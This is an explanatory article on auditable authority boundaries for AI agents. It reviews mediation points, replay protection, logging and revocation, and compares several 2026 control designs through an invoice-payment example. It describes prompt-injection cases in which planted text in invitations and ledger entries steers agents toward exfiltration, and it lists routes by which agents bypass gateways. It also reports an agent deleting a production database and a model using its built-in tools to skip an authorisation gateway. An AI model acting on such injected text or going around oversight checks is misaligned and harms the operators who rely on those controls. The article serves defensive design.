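# Auditable authority boundaries for AI agents: request inspection, denial, replay protection, logging and revocation

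## What a mediation point is and the five properties it needs

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and a surrounding program carries them out. It acts by sending requests to systems outside the model, such as web services, databases and the host machine's operating system. An authority boundary limits what those requests can cause. It consists of mediation points (components outside the agent that allow or deny each request before it takes effect), the rules they apply, and the credentials the agent can use. The boundary is auditable if a third party can check afterwards what the agent requested, what the mediation point decided and on whose authority.

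Computer scientists worked out most of the underlying ideas in the 1970s, for machines that many people shared. Agents raise the same problem in a harder form, because the program that selects the requests now works from ordinary language, some of it written by strangers. An email or a supplier's invoice sits in the same input as the employer's instructions.

### From a model's output to an effect

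Suppose a company lets an accounts agent pay approved supplier invoices of up to 5,000 euros each from one bank account. The agent asks to pay invoice 4471 for 1,840 euros.

The language model inside the agent only takes in and produces text, so it cannot pay anyone itself. Before the task starts, the harness (the program around the model) adds a list of tools to the model's input, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. To make a payment, the model outputs a structured call containing the name of the payment tool, the invoice number, the amount, the payee and the account to debit. The harness turns this call into a message to the payment service and attaches a credential (a secret or signed token that the service accepts as proof of who is calling). The service moves the money and returns a result. The harness adds that result to the model's input, where it can influence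 the next call.

The call is only text until the harness acts on it, so it can be checked between the model's output and the payment service. A mediation point does this by comparing the call with the policy, then passing the call on or refusing it. Here, the policy requires that the invoice be on the approved list, the amount be at most 5,000 euros and the account be the agreed one.

A company could also instruct or train the model to stay within the limit. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, consider such training a useful first filter because fewer bad calls then reach the check. They reject it as the only control because a trained model complies only with some probability, nobody can verify its compliance against every hostile input, and its compliance leaves no record of a decision. They also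 argue for keeping the boundary outside the component that training optimises, citing research on reward hacking, in which a trained system satisfies the objective its designers measured while defeating the one they meant.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common format that tool servers use to describe their tools to language-model applications and to exchange calls and results with them. An application that follows the protocol can use tools from many suppliers without special code for each one. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits, so what the protocol leaves unchecked matters to many deployments.

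### Who sent the request, and whether it may go ahead

Authentication establishes who sent a request, while authorisation determines whether the sender may take the requested action. For invoice 4471, a valid token shows that the message came from the accounts agent, but it would show the same thing if the message requested a payment of 50,000 euros to a stranger. The Model Context Protocol has an authorisation framework for web connections, but Surapani and colleagues note that it governs only the hop from the application to the tool server. The token does not identify the human the agent is working for or the task that justifies the call.

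Software with valid credentials can still do damage. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the standard case. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had given a compiler permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and allowed the write, which destroyed the billing records.

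Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler running "with authority stemming from two sources", the user's and its own, with no way to specify which it was using for a given write. Nobody had forged anything. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. Patches were inadequate because a rule against output to that directory would have blocked its legitimate users, and a new system call for choosing between the two authorities was not enough once some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and permit its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and a file name alone would grant no permission.

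Surapani and colleagues describe an agent in the same position as Tymshare's compiler. A user asks it to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message includes a request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was read-only, and the payment service receives a valid credential and pays. The service identified its caller correctly but could not detect that a stranger's email had started the chain. The compiler followed fixed code, whereas an agent's choice depends on its prompt and partly on chance, and the attacker's request arrives inside a document that the agent has good reason to read.

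The same survey arranges the parties in a principal hierarchy to track whose authority applies. A principal is a person, organisation or program whose authority someone can name, limit and record.

| Layer | Principal | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human user, the source of legitimate authority | The finance employee who assigns the task |
| 1 | Operator, who configures the agent and sets policy | The company |
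| 2 | Orchestrator agent, which plans and delegates | The accounts agent |
| 3 | Sub-agents, which carry out parts of the task | A helper that matches invoices to orders |
| 4 | Tool endpoints | The payment service, the invoice inbox |

Authority passes down the table and should narrow, or at least not widen, at each step, while text passes up it. An agent needs permission to read an inbox, but outsiders can leave instructions there. Surapani and colleagues therefore want the mediation point to check two histories together: who passed authority to whom, and where the content behind the request came from.

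In their constructed example, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a sentence asking for salary details to be sent to an outside address. The model's output includes a call to the personnel system and another to send an email. The mediation point refuses both because the user delegated only the reading of a calendar and because the arguments derive from untrusted text, so it doesn't have to recognise the sentence as an attack. Few organisations seem able to trace authority this way. The survey cites 2026 industry figures in which 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments, but cautions that the figures may be unrepresentative.

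### Requirements from the 1970s

The US Air Force wanted to run secret and unclassified work on the same computers, for users with different clearances. It had to assume that a legitimate user might write programs to defeat the controls. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) based the solution on a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a user's program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do.

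Anderson set three criteria for such a mechanism, with a reason for each. It must be tamper-proof, since anyone who can alter it can alter its decisions. It must always be invoked. If a program has to run without the check, that program becomes part of the security mechanism and must also be tamper-proof and verifiable. Finally, the mechanism must be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it always decides correctly.

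Anderson applied the criteria to GCOS III, an operating system for a Honeywell computer, and GCOS III failed them. The computer's hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, but it suspended this check while most of the operating system's own code ran, including code that was working on a user's behalf, so the mechanism was not always invoked. If the operating system itself were counted as the mechanism, it would be far too large to verify, since GCOS III and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. A company that relies on the agent's harness to police its own tool calls faces the same problem, because someone must then verify all of the harness's code.

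Anderson's concept also assumes that the system has identified every user and protected the communications between users and the machine. A mediation point for agents needs the same assumption, because if it cannot identify which agent sent a request, it has no basis for choosing the rules to apply.

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* generalised the second of Anderson's criteria into complete mediation, the principle that the system must check every access to every object for authority. This includes accesses during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when designers tend to make exceptions. Saltzer and Schroeder were also sceptical of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

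Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults holds that a request should fail unless some rule permits it. The reason is that people are more likely to notice a request that was wrongly denied than one that was wrongly permitted. Suppose a company pays only the invoices on an approved list. If a clerk leaves one out, the supplier goes unpaid and complains. If the company instead pays every invoice except those on a suspect list, the same mistake means it pays a fraudster and may never find out. A mediation point that fails closed applies the same default when the check itself breaks down, denying any request it cannot finish checking. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, arguing that nobody knew how to build a system without flaws.

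### Five properties

An auditable boundary needs a mediation point with five properties: inspection, denial, replay protection, tamper-evident logging and revocation. Each addresses a failure that the other four do not.

Inspection means that the mediation point checks what a request would do, including its arguments, against the policy before the request is carried out. Without inspection, the mediation point can detect only that the accounts agent is calling the payment tool, so it must either allow all such calls or refuse them all. If it allows them and the agent requests a payment of 18,400 euros instead of 1,840, the request passes and the log shows only another permitted use of the tool.

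Denial means that a request the policy does not permit has no effect. A system that inspects every call but only raises an alert when it finds a violation does not provide denial. With such a system, the company could have a detailed record of a forbidden 18,400-euro payment and revoke the agent's authority within a minute, but the money would already have left the account.

Suppose next that the payment service is slow to answer, and the harness sends the request for invoice 4471 a second time. Both copies pass inspection because the invoice is on the approved list, the amount is below the limit and the account is correct, so the company pays twice, for a total of 3,680 euros. Replay protection ensures that an authorisation for one effect produces that effect at most once. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an early form in which users whose typing others might observe had a printed list of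 single-use passwords and crossed them off one by one. Modern systems use nonces, which are values that the receiver accepts only once, and grants, which are signed permissions for a stated action, holder and period.

In auditing, "replay" can also mean re-running a decision. An auditor may want to take the stored request for invoice 4471, apply the policy that was in force that day and see whether the answer is again "allow". This decision re-run sends nothing to the payment service and must remain possible for as long as anyone may ask questions. The system must also prevent anyone from reusing the original message to obtain a second payment, starting the moment the first one goes through. A system that did this by discarding each request after the decision would make re-runs impossible.

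Tamper-evident logging means that the system records each request, the decision and its grounds, including denials, in a form that exposes later changes. In one common method, each entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it. Without this property, the boundary may work perfectly, but outsiders have to trust the operator that it does. An administrator who approved a false invoice could delete the entry without detection, and so could an intruder. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that recording a break-in could substitute for preventing it, because a clever attacker could undo records of tampering that the computer itself stored.

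Revocation means withdrawing authority before it expires. If the company discovers that someone has slipped false invoices into the approved list, the agent's permission may still run to the end of the month. Unless someone can cancel that permission, every false invoice under 5,000 euros will pass inspection until then. The company could shut down the payment tool, but that would stop honest payments too. Revocation is also hard to time. Saltzer and Schroeder considered an owner who withdraws access to a file while someone is using it, and noted that letting the user finish may be unacceptable and that cutting the user off may cause severe disruption.

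These properties cover how a mediation point should treat requests, but not how a company should decide what authority to give. Surapani and colleagues address more of that decision in the seven requirements they propose. Three of the requirements (runtime enforcement, time limits with revocability, and audit records) correspond closely to four of the properties here. The rest concern the authority itself, for instance that a delegate should never receive more than the delegator holds, or that an agent should not be able to combine permitted reads to learn facts outside its task. They found no mechanism that computes this last kind of limit. None of the seven mentions reuse, although the survey's threat model includes an attacker who replays calls. This omission is serious for payments, because the duplicate of invoice 4471 could satisfy every other condition on the list.

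All five properties also depend on complete mediation. If a file on the agent's machine contains the password to the company's bank account, the agent can pay invoice 4471, or anything else, without a request reaching the mediation point, and the log will have no record of the payment.

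## Four views of how to limit an agent's authority

The accounts agent needs some authority to pay suppliers, but designers of agent systems disagree about where to limit it. Some rely on a mediation point that checks every request. Others want the agent to hold no authority until someone issues permission for one exact action. Others want to shrink what the agent can reach so that there is less to check. Still others put more weight on good records, because nobody can list every harm in advance. The disagreement matters most when a request satisfies every rule and is still wrong, for example when someone has slipped a false invoice onto the approved list.

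The main proposals all date from 2026, and most come from people who build or sell the kind of system they recommend.

### A mediation point that judges every request

In *Faramesh*, Fatmi (2026) criticises existing agent software for treating a request as permitted unless something stops it. Orchestration programs help a model choose its next tool, protocols check that the call is well formed, and identity systems establish who may use the tool. If the tool makes a payment, monitoring systems report it after the money has gone. None of these systems decides whether that particular payment may go ahead, so Fatmi, who works at the company behind Faramesh, adds a compulsory step to make that decision, called the action authorisation boundary.

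The boundary is a function B of three inputs: the requested action A, the policy P and the system state S, which might include how much the agent has spent today. It returns permit, defer or deny, and the action runs only if B(A, P, S) = permit. A deferred request waits, typically for a human. If the policy is missing or the check times out, the action does not run.

A rule written for one wording of an action could miss others, because a model may call the same payment "pay", "transfer" or "settle", change the order of the arguments or add an irrelevant field. Faramesh therefore converts each request into a canonical form with fixed fields for the actor, target system, operation, resource, parameters, context and how far the effects could spread. It discards the model's explanation for the action. It then computes a hash of the canonical form, a short fingerprint that changes if the content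 changes. The boundary signs its permission for that fingerprint, and the program that carries out actions rejects any request without a matching signature.

For invoice 4471, the canonical form lists the accounts agent, the operation "pay", the invoice number, the payee, the account and the amount of 1,840 euros. The policy permits this payment. If the agent later asks for 18,400 euros, the fingerprint no longer matches the signed permission, and a new request for that amount would exceed the 5,000-euro limit. The same three inputs always produce the same decision, so an auditor who has kept them can re-run it months later.

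Fatmi achieves this certainty by leaving out intent. The boundary does not check whether the agent understood its task or whether an attacker misled it, because Fatmi thinks such judgements would destroy the guarantee of identical answers. As a result, the boundary issues a permit for a false invoice if it is on the approved list.

Fatmi tested a prototype on one Apple workstation. The median decision took 2.24 milliseconds, 10,000 variants of one request all produced the same fingerprint, and none of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly succeeded. The reported coverage of 0.9987 during the bypass tests fits poorly with these results. Fatmi defines coverage as one minus the share of execution attempts that ran without a valid permission, so taken literally, 13 in every 10,000 attempts ran without one. Fatmi attributes the gap to probes that the test program injected on purpose, but a blocked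 probe should not have lowered the figure. Faramesh also has a "shadow mode" for trying out a policy, which records decisions without enforcing them. A company that runs it has no boundary by Fatmi's definition.

Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, argues that a mediation point cannot judge a request in isolation. For example, an agent may be allowed to query the customer database and email business partners. Each action is harmless alone, but an agent that does one after the other could send customer data to an outsider. AARM, a specification for products that others would build, requires the mediation point to keep a record of the session, including the user's original request, the earlier actions and the sensitivity of the data the agent has read, and to evaluate each new request against that record.

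Errico divides the difficult requests into four classes. The first is forbidden actions, such as deleting a production database, which the system denies in any context. The second is actions that the policy permits but the system denies because they do not fit the session. The third is actions that the policy would normally deny but the system may allow because they clearly match what the user asked for, such as deleting test records after the user says "clean up my test data". The fourth is requests that the system cannot yet judge, which it suspends until it has more information. The mediation point can also change a request's parameters or ask a human to approve it.

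Suppose the finance employee in the invoice case asks the agent to pay the week's approved invoices, and the agent reads an email and then asks to change a supplier's bank details. An AARM system could refuse the change because it has nothing to do with the instruction, even though the company may well let the agent edit supplier records. Errico recommends measuring such drift by turning the original request and the new action into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and subtracting their cosine similarity from one. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. This measure would probably do little against the false invoice, because paying it is about as close in meaning to "pay the week's invoices" as paying a real one.

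Errico also compares four places to put the mediation point. The right-hand column applies each to the accounts agent.

| Placement | What it can observe | What can go around it | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol gateway, on the network between agent and tools | Tool names and arguments, but the user's request only if someone passes it on | Direct web calls, database connections and shell commands | It checks amount and payee but misses a payment sent straight to the bank |
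| Software library, inside the agent's program | The conversation, the agent's memory and any reasoning the framework exposes | Any code that calls a tool without using the library | It can compare the payment with the employee's instruction, but a bug could skip the check |
| Kernel, the core of the operating system | Files opened, programs started and network connections made | An attack on the kernel itself, or work on another machine | It can block an unknown server but cannot distinguish 1,840 euros from 18,400 |
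| Vendor integration, inside the systems of a company that hosts the agent | Whatever the vendor exposes | Any action for which the vendor does not consult the customer's rules | The company writes the rules and trusts the vendor to apply them before each payment |

Errico recommends layered controls because the library has the most context and the kernel is the hardest to avoid. A kernel monitor cannot meet the specification by itself because it cannot recognize a payment. A library can, but it runs inside the program around the model, alongside the code it is supposed to restrain. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the specification, which treats that program as potentially compromised.

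Google has gone furthest towards using AI to make the judgement. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes a system for Google's own staff and agents that evaluates each action on each resource. Fixed rules form a "floor". A reasoning engine on top of them uses information about the person or agent, the data and the work they are supposed to be doing to allow, deny or challenge the action. A challenge asks for more evidence, such as a written justification, a touch on a security key or approval from a manager.

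A large model would be too slow to reason about every request from scratch. Google's design therefore uses AI in advance to extract facts from personnel files, project assignments and documents, and stores them for quick use. The system makes each fast decision by applying detailed rules to these facts. Slower analysis looks for patterns across many actions and can restrict someone's access afterwards. To re-run a fast decision, an auditor would need the stored facts as they stood at the time, including any that the AI got wrong.

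Valente and Zalewski illustrate this with SalesGenie, an imaginary agent that is allowed to read sales reports but tries to open a confidential strategy document. Google's older access system lets it through because the agent and the employee who prompted it both have valid identities and machines. Under the new design, the engine finds that the employee works only on financial-services accounts in one region and that a policy requires a matching work assignment for such documents. The employee must confirm that the request was intended and then get approval from the team that owns the document. If these challenges fail, the system reduces the employee's access.

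Applied to invoice 4471, such an engine might detect that the supplier is new, that its bank details changed yesterday and that the employee in charge has never dealt with this supplier. It could then prompt her to confirm the payment. The best argument for contextual judgement is that a payment to a fraudster can satisfy every fixed rule and still look odd to someone who knows the business. The evidence is thin, however. *Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026) reports that early deployments inside Google have improved the detection of access abuse, but gives no figures for the size of the improvement or how often the system challenges honest work.

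### Permission for one exact action

A mediation point in front of a powerful credential has to catch every misuse of it. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) removes the credential from the agent, which can only submit proposals. A component called the airlock decides whether to issue a signed certificate for a proposal. A second component, the broker, can change the company's systems but acts only on a valid certificate. He and Yu, of OpenKedge.io, designed this for agents that run cloud infrastructure, and the same steps would work for a payment.

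The airlock first turns the proposal into a contract with fixed fields: pay 1,840 euros to this payee from this account, on condition that the invoice is approved and unpaid, with a stated way to reverse the payment. It gathers evidence, such as the invoice and the matching purchase order, and computes a fingerprint of it. It then scores the possible consequences with a weighted sum:

R = αB + βP + γD + δI + ηU

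B is the "blast radius", or how many systems and services the action affects. P is any expansion of privileges, D is the sensitivity of the data, I is how hard the action is to reverse, and U is the uncertainty in the evidence. Engineers set the weights by replaying past incidents and comparing the results with expert opinion, and they err towards too much scrutiny when the uncertainty is high.

The score, together with company policy and local law, determines how much checking the proposal needs. Restarting a simple service needs only a policy check. Rolling back a software release also needs signed votes from a group of automated validators, and opening a firewall needs human signatures as well. An agent may never delete audit logs. A payment of 1,840 euros affects little, but the company may not get the money back, so the result would depend heavily on the weight given to I.

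If the proposal passes, the airlock signs a certificate that contains the contract, the evidence fingerprint, the approvals, the policy version and a validity period. The certificate also contains a revocation epoch, a number that the company increases to cancel outstanding certificates. Just before paying, the broker rechecks all this and compares the evidence with the current state of the world. If the supplier's bank details have changed since the approval, the broker stops. This prevents a common error in which a system acts on a condition that was true when checked but no longer holds.

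He and Yu draw four invariants, conditions that must always hold, from their analysis of possible attacks:

- A proposal is not authority. The agent's request to pay invoice 4471 has no effect until the airlock has admitted the corresponding contract.
- Approval is bound to evidence. Each approver signs the contract and the evidence fingerprint together, so nobody can transfer an approval for 1,840 euros to a payment of 18,400, or to the same invoice with new bank details.
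- Execution is "sovereign", meaning that the institution keeps control of it. The broker pays under an identity that the company controls, and never with the agent's credentials.
- Authority is revocable and replayable. The company can withdraw a certificate before the broker acts on it, and an auditor can reconstruct the decision from the stored records.

The case for this design is strongest when the agent's job is broad. He and Yu describe an agent that tries to end a service outage by proposing to change network rules, add servers, replace database passwords, undo a software release and export diagnostic logs. Each step is plausible, and a standing permission to "fix outages" would cover them all, although the network change could expose private services and the logs could contain personal data. With certificates, someone or something has to justify each step with current evidence, and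 a human's approval of the network change does not cover the export.

He and Yu sketch a proof that no agent can change anything without a certificate. The proof assumes that the infrastructure accepts changes only from the broker and that nobody has stolen the airlock's signing key. It does not show that the evidence is true. He and Yu acknowledge that an authorised source could sign false evidence. The false invoice is such a case, and the airlock would issue a valid certificate for the wrong payment.

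Their list of broker checks also omits whether the broker has already used the certificate. If the harness submits the certificate for invoice 4471 twice while it is valid, the comparison with the present state should catch the duplicate, provided that the evidence included the invoice's unpaid status and the payment system has already updated it. Two copies that arrive almost together might both pass.

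He and Yu ran a prototype on a single workstation with 500 sample contracts, which three engineers had labelled with the correct decisions. Five runs gave 2,500 attempts. The cloud services that would have carried out the changes were simulated, so the experiment tests whether the prototype works at a tolerable speed, but gives little indication of how many sound proposals it would reject at a real company.

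### Less for the agent to reach

A certificate for each action still requires a correct decision each time. In *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock prefers to reduce the agent's capability "so there is less to judge in the first place". Cloudflare published the model in August 2026 and has a commercial interest in its conclusion, because the article recommends running such controls on a programmable platform of the kind the company sells.

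The unit of authority in this model is a single task, such as tonight's invoice run. Tomorrow's run is a new task with a new grant, even if the same software carries it out. Silverlock sets out five principles:

1. Credentials last only as long as the task and work only together with a secret key that the harness holds, so a stolen credential is useless by itself.
2. The harness and the network enforce the limits. A sentence in the prompt may express them but cannot enforce them.
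3. Human approval is exceptional, because people who see a constant stream of harmless requests stop reading them.
4. The company adjusts permissions on the evidence of past runs, after review, and only for future tasks.
5. During a task, authority can shrink but never grow. A mechanism called the Trust Ratchet removes capabilities when the agent reads protected data.

A task's capability ceiling is the most that the task can do. Before the agent starts, the system computes the ceiling by intersecting an approved template for the task, the authority of the person who started it and the authority of the agent service, then applying any limits set by the resource owners. Suppose the template allows payments of up to 5,000 euros from account A. The finance employee may pay up to 3,000 euros from accounts A and B, the agent service may pay up to 10,000 euros from any account, and the treasurer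 allows payments only to registered suppliers. The ceiling is then 3,000 euros per payment, from account A, to registered suppliers. Invoice 4471 is within this ceiling. The template alone would also have allowed a 4,000-euro payment, but that exceeds the ceiling because an employee cannot gain authority by delegating to an agent.

This addresses the confused deputy problem, because tonight's task never receives powers the employee lacks, even if the accounts agent runs on a service with wide powers. The company also writes only one template for each kind of task, however often the agent runs it, and an auditor can read the template before the task starts.

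Silverlock gives an example that shows how little this relies on the model's good behaviour. An agent compares a payment processor's report with two company ledgers every night. Someone has hidden an instruction in a ledger entry, telling the agent to attach the full account history to a support case at the processor. The agent tries to obey, but by then it has read protected data and the system has removed its access to the support tool, so the harness refuses the request. The network separately blocks a direct connection to the same address. The agent can still post its result to the finance channel, but only as a status and a set of totals, with no free-text field where it could hide anything.

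The model still requires a check on every request, because a ceiling limits nothing unless it is enforced. Checking whether a payment exceeds 3,000 euros takes less judgement than deciding whether it fits the employee's purpose. Silverlock argues that an attacker can influence any estimate of purpose through the same text that misled the agent.

A low ceiling does not prevent harmful actions that fall within it. Silverlock acknowledges that data can still leak through an approved destination that an attacker has compromised. Likewise, the agent could pay the false invoice if the amount is under the limit and the supplier is registered. The company could narrow the template further, so that each run can pay only invoices approved before it began, identified by number. The agent then could not pay an invoice added during the run. A ceiling this narrow begins to resemble a set of certificates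 for exact actions, except that the company sets it before the agent proposes anything.

The intersection is also awkward when an agent works for several people at once. Silverlock gives the example of Alice, who may see revenue data, and Bob, who may not. An agent in their shared channel summarises a document that only Alice can open, and then Bob asks the agent a question. Its answer may leak the data, but restricting the agent to what both may see removes much of its value. Silverlock does not claim to have solved this and knows of no widely used system that has. The model covers only tasks with one effective authority, fixed in advance.

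Silverlock describes a reference architecture and gives no measurements of it. The most important unknown is how often real tasks need something the template's author left out. Each such omission stops legitimate work, and a company tired of the interruptions may write looser templates.

### Records for harms that nobody foresaw

Suppose a supplier splits a job worth 14,700 euros into three invoices of 4,900. The supplier is on the approved list, and each invoice is below the 5,000-euro limit. The company has no rule against splitting because nobody had thought of it. A mediation point would allow all three payments, and so would an airlock that considers each proposal separately. An auditor who compares three months of payments can find the pattern, try to recover the money and propose a new rule.

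Much of the argument for keeping records rests on cases like this. A rule covers only the cases its author anticipated, and contextual judgement has limits too. Errico leaves open whether some attacks will always look the same as legitimate work. If they do, some harmful requests will pass every check, and the company's ability to respond will depend on the records it kept. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) go further and claim in *Auditable Agents* that no agent system can be accountable without auditability.

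*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes auditability among its principles for agents, meaning that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after the work. It asks developers to record inputs, tool calls, parameters, outcomes and the agent's reasoning, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved documents. Companies that deploy agents should protect the logs from tampering and monitor them for problems. When several agents work together, the operator of the system coordinating them is responsible for keeping their records consistent.

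Unlike a list of payments, reasoning records might explain why the agent paid a strange invoice. But they are the least trustworthy part of the file, because a document that misleads the agent can also distort the agent's account of its reasoning. Silverlock therefore accepts a model's own reports only as a supplement to events that outside components have recorded.

*Right to History* (2026) criticises universities and companies for building "the policy layer but not the evidence layer". LangGraph, a framework for building agents, can pause an agent and wait for a human, but the pause leaves no verifiable history. Other systems set limits or issue temporary permissions but produce no lasting record that an outsider could check. If the company and a supplier later disagree about who authorised a payment, the company may have enforced a good policy and still be unable to prove that it did.

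These works do not propose giving up prevention. Nian and colleagues, for example, combine their records with a check before execution. The disagreement is over how much a good record can compensate for a weak check. For payments, that depends largely on whether the bank can get the money back. Fatmi adds that ordinary logs are poor evidence even afterwards. They show the effect of an action but usually lack the exact request and the state on which a decision would have depended, so nobody can tell from them whether a stricter policy would have stopped the action.

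In *External Admission Boundary for Pre-Execution AI Action Control*, an independent researcher who publishes as Felix B. (2026) raises the more basic objection that audit logs, dashboards and the ability to roll back changes cannot establish who has final authority before an action begins. Even a signed record from before a payment proves only that someone made a decision, not that the payment would have failed without that decision.

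B. calls a control an external admission boundary if the executor, meaning whatever system can carry out the action, must first get an "allow" from an authority outside its trust domain. That decision must apply to the action that actually takes place. A refusal, a timeout or a missing answer must stop the action, and the executor must be unable to approve its own requests. A control that lacks this separation is a "surrogate boundary", which looks like a boundary but lets the executor decide whether to act.

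Suppose, for example, that the harness writes a signed entry, "payment approved", for invoice 4471 and then calls the bank. The log looks correct. But if the company switches off the approval service and the harness still pays, then the harness had the authority to pay all along, and the entries showed only that it usually recorded an approval first.

The other designs differ on the same questions. A gateway passes if the bank accepts payments only through it. Errico's software library fails if it runs in the same program as the agent, because that program could skip it. Vendor integration also fails when the vendor can act without consulting the customer. The airlock and the broker do better, since the broker cannot sign its own certificates. Silverlock's model passes if the harness cannot use the credential without the access engine's approval. B. does not define "trust domain", so two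 components that one administrator controls could count as one domain or two.

The document has no official standing because it is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The first version is dated 16 May 2026 and expires on 17 November 2026 unless someone replaces it. The Task Force asks readers to cite such drafts only as work in progress. The case for records also partly survives the document's argument, because an outside authority that applied the company's existing rules would have admitted all three of the 4,900-euro invoices.

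### Where the views conflict and where they combine

Several of these disagreements are about measurable facts, including whether a system can reliably judge an agent's purpose when an attacker has written part of the evidence. Google's design relies on the system doing this often enough to be useful, while Fatmi leaves that judgment out of the boundary and Silverlock tries to make it matter less. To settle the question, researchers would need to report how many harmful requests such a system allows, and how many legitimate ones it interrupts, when attackers know how it works.

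Another factor is how well a company can describe a task before it starts. Paying approved invoices is repetitive, so a template could cover nearly all of it. Repairing an unfamiliar fault is much less predictable, which favours certificates issued as the work proceeds. Certificates are worth using if conditions often change between approval and action. If a supplier's bank details almost never change during a ten-minute task, a second check just before payment adds little.

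How far a company can rely on records depends on how quickly someone would discover a harm and how much of it the company could undo. A company could reasonably rely on records for a ledger, because a wrong entry is easy to correct, but insist on prevention for a confidential document, because it can't easily undo a disclosure to a stranger. It still needs complete mediation whichever design it chooses.

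Much of the rest can be combined. Silverlock regards the Agent Access Model as compatible with Google's design because a low ceiling leaves the reasoning engine fewer actions to evaluate. He and Yu already send low-risk proposals through a simple policy check and keep validators and human signatures for serious ones. B. accepts signed records as a useful addition to a boundary that controls execution. For invoice 4471, the company could set a ceiling of 3,000 euros for the night's run, check each payment against the approved list, require a certificate with a human signature whenever a supplier's bank details are new, and keep records that would reveal split invoices.

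The designs differ on whether context may add authority during a task. AARM lets a mediation point turn a default "deny" into an "allow" if the request clearly matches what the user asked for. The Agent Access Model forbids this. If the finance employee tells the agent halfway through the task to also pay a 4,000-euro invoice, an AARM system may allow it or ask someone to approve it. Under the Agent Access Model, a person with enough authority has to start a new task.

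## Whether every action really passes the mediation point

A company that combines these designs still controls only the requests that reach them. If the accounts agent has a browser that is still logged in to the bank's website, it can make a payment there that bypasses all five controls, as it could with a stored bank password. Revoking the agent's grant does not end that login. An auditor who verifies every log entry will find nothing wrong, because a payment that never reached the mediation point leaves no gap in the log. The auditor would find the payment only by comparing the log with the bank's statement.

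Formal guarantees also depend on every action passing the mediation point. He and Yu (2026) prove that in *KedgeFlow*, a system for issuing and enforcing single-use permissions, every request the gateway sends to a protected system matches a permission issued independently of the agent. The proof assumes that the protected effect can be reached only through the gateway. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) require an agent to attach a mathematical proof to each tool call, showing that the call respects an agreed contract. A small program checks the proof before running the call. Their guarantee covers even a malicious agent, but only because the agent runs in a sandbox whose only outlets are the contract's tools.

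### The routes to list

To find routes around the mediation point, the company has to examine what the running agent can reach, which may be more than the design documents show. He and Yu name direct programming interfaces, shell credentials, remote sessions, sub-agents, administrative clients and inherited tokens as routes that an operator must list and restrict. Neither a check inside the agent's own software nor a gateway that listens only on the local machine closes any of these routes. The list should also include built-in tools and outbound connections.

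| Route | What it is | For the accounts agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct interface | The target's own web interface for programs, or a database connection | The bank's payment interface, if it accepts calls from anywhere |
| Shell | A command line that can run any installed program | A script that submits a payment file |
| Built-in tools | File, web and command tools supplied with the agent's software | A browser tool that can open the bank's website |
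| Sub-agents | Helpers that the agent starts | The invoice matcher, if it starts with the agent's full permissions |
| Inherited credentials | Secrets that a program receives from the machine or from whoever started it | The finance employee's open banking session |
| Administrative clients | Programs for changing settings and permissions | The console where the treasurer sets limits and payees |
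| Outbound network connections | Any address the machine can contact | An outside service that can itself start a payment |

Companies can easily overlook an agent program's built-in tools, which can let the agent act without going through an authorisation gateway. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that runs on a separate machine from the agent. Kodathala tested it with two agent programs and left their own shell, file and web tools switched on. The model used those tools for the sensitive action, and the gateway never received a request.

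Other routes take more than one step. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that an agent without permission to delete a backup might still be able to assume an administrator's role, edit the access policy, retrieve a stored token or ask a more powerful helper service to delete it. The inventory therefore has to cover every service that can issue credentials or act on the agent's behalf. The accounts agent has such a route if it can edit supplier records, because changing a supplier's account number redirects the next approved payment.

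Jarmak also recounts a practitioner's report from spring 2026 of an agent that deleted a production database in nine seconds. The company could not recover its backups because the same credentials reached both the database and the backup store. Nobody has verified the report independently, but any company can check whether its own credentials reach both.

### Checks that cover one tool

Operating systems have had to control access by untrusted programs for decades, and *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses operating systems as a checklist for agents. Ring 0 is the processor mode that gives the core of an operating system full control of the machine. Li and colleagues argue that agents are in a comparable position by default, because everything the model outputs runs with the full authority of the user who started the agent.

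They took 116 mechanisms from standard textbooks, in 19 groups such as files, networking and identity, and looked for a counterpart to each in the software around the model. Only 11 had a counterpart that behaved essentially the same way. Another 26 had one that served the same function, but its protection depended on the model following instructions or on a check that did not cover every route. Fourteen had counterparts that worked so differently that the usual security reasoning no longer applied, and 65 had none. The missing mechanisms were mostly protections, including privilege separation, resource limits and an audit trail that the audited program cannot change.

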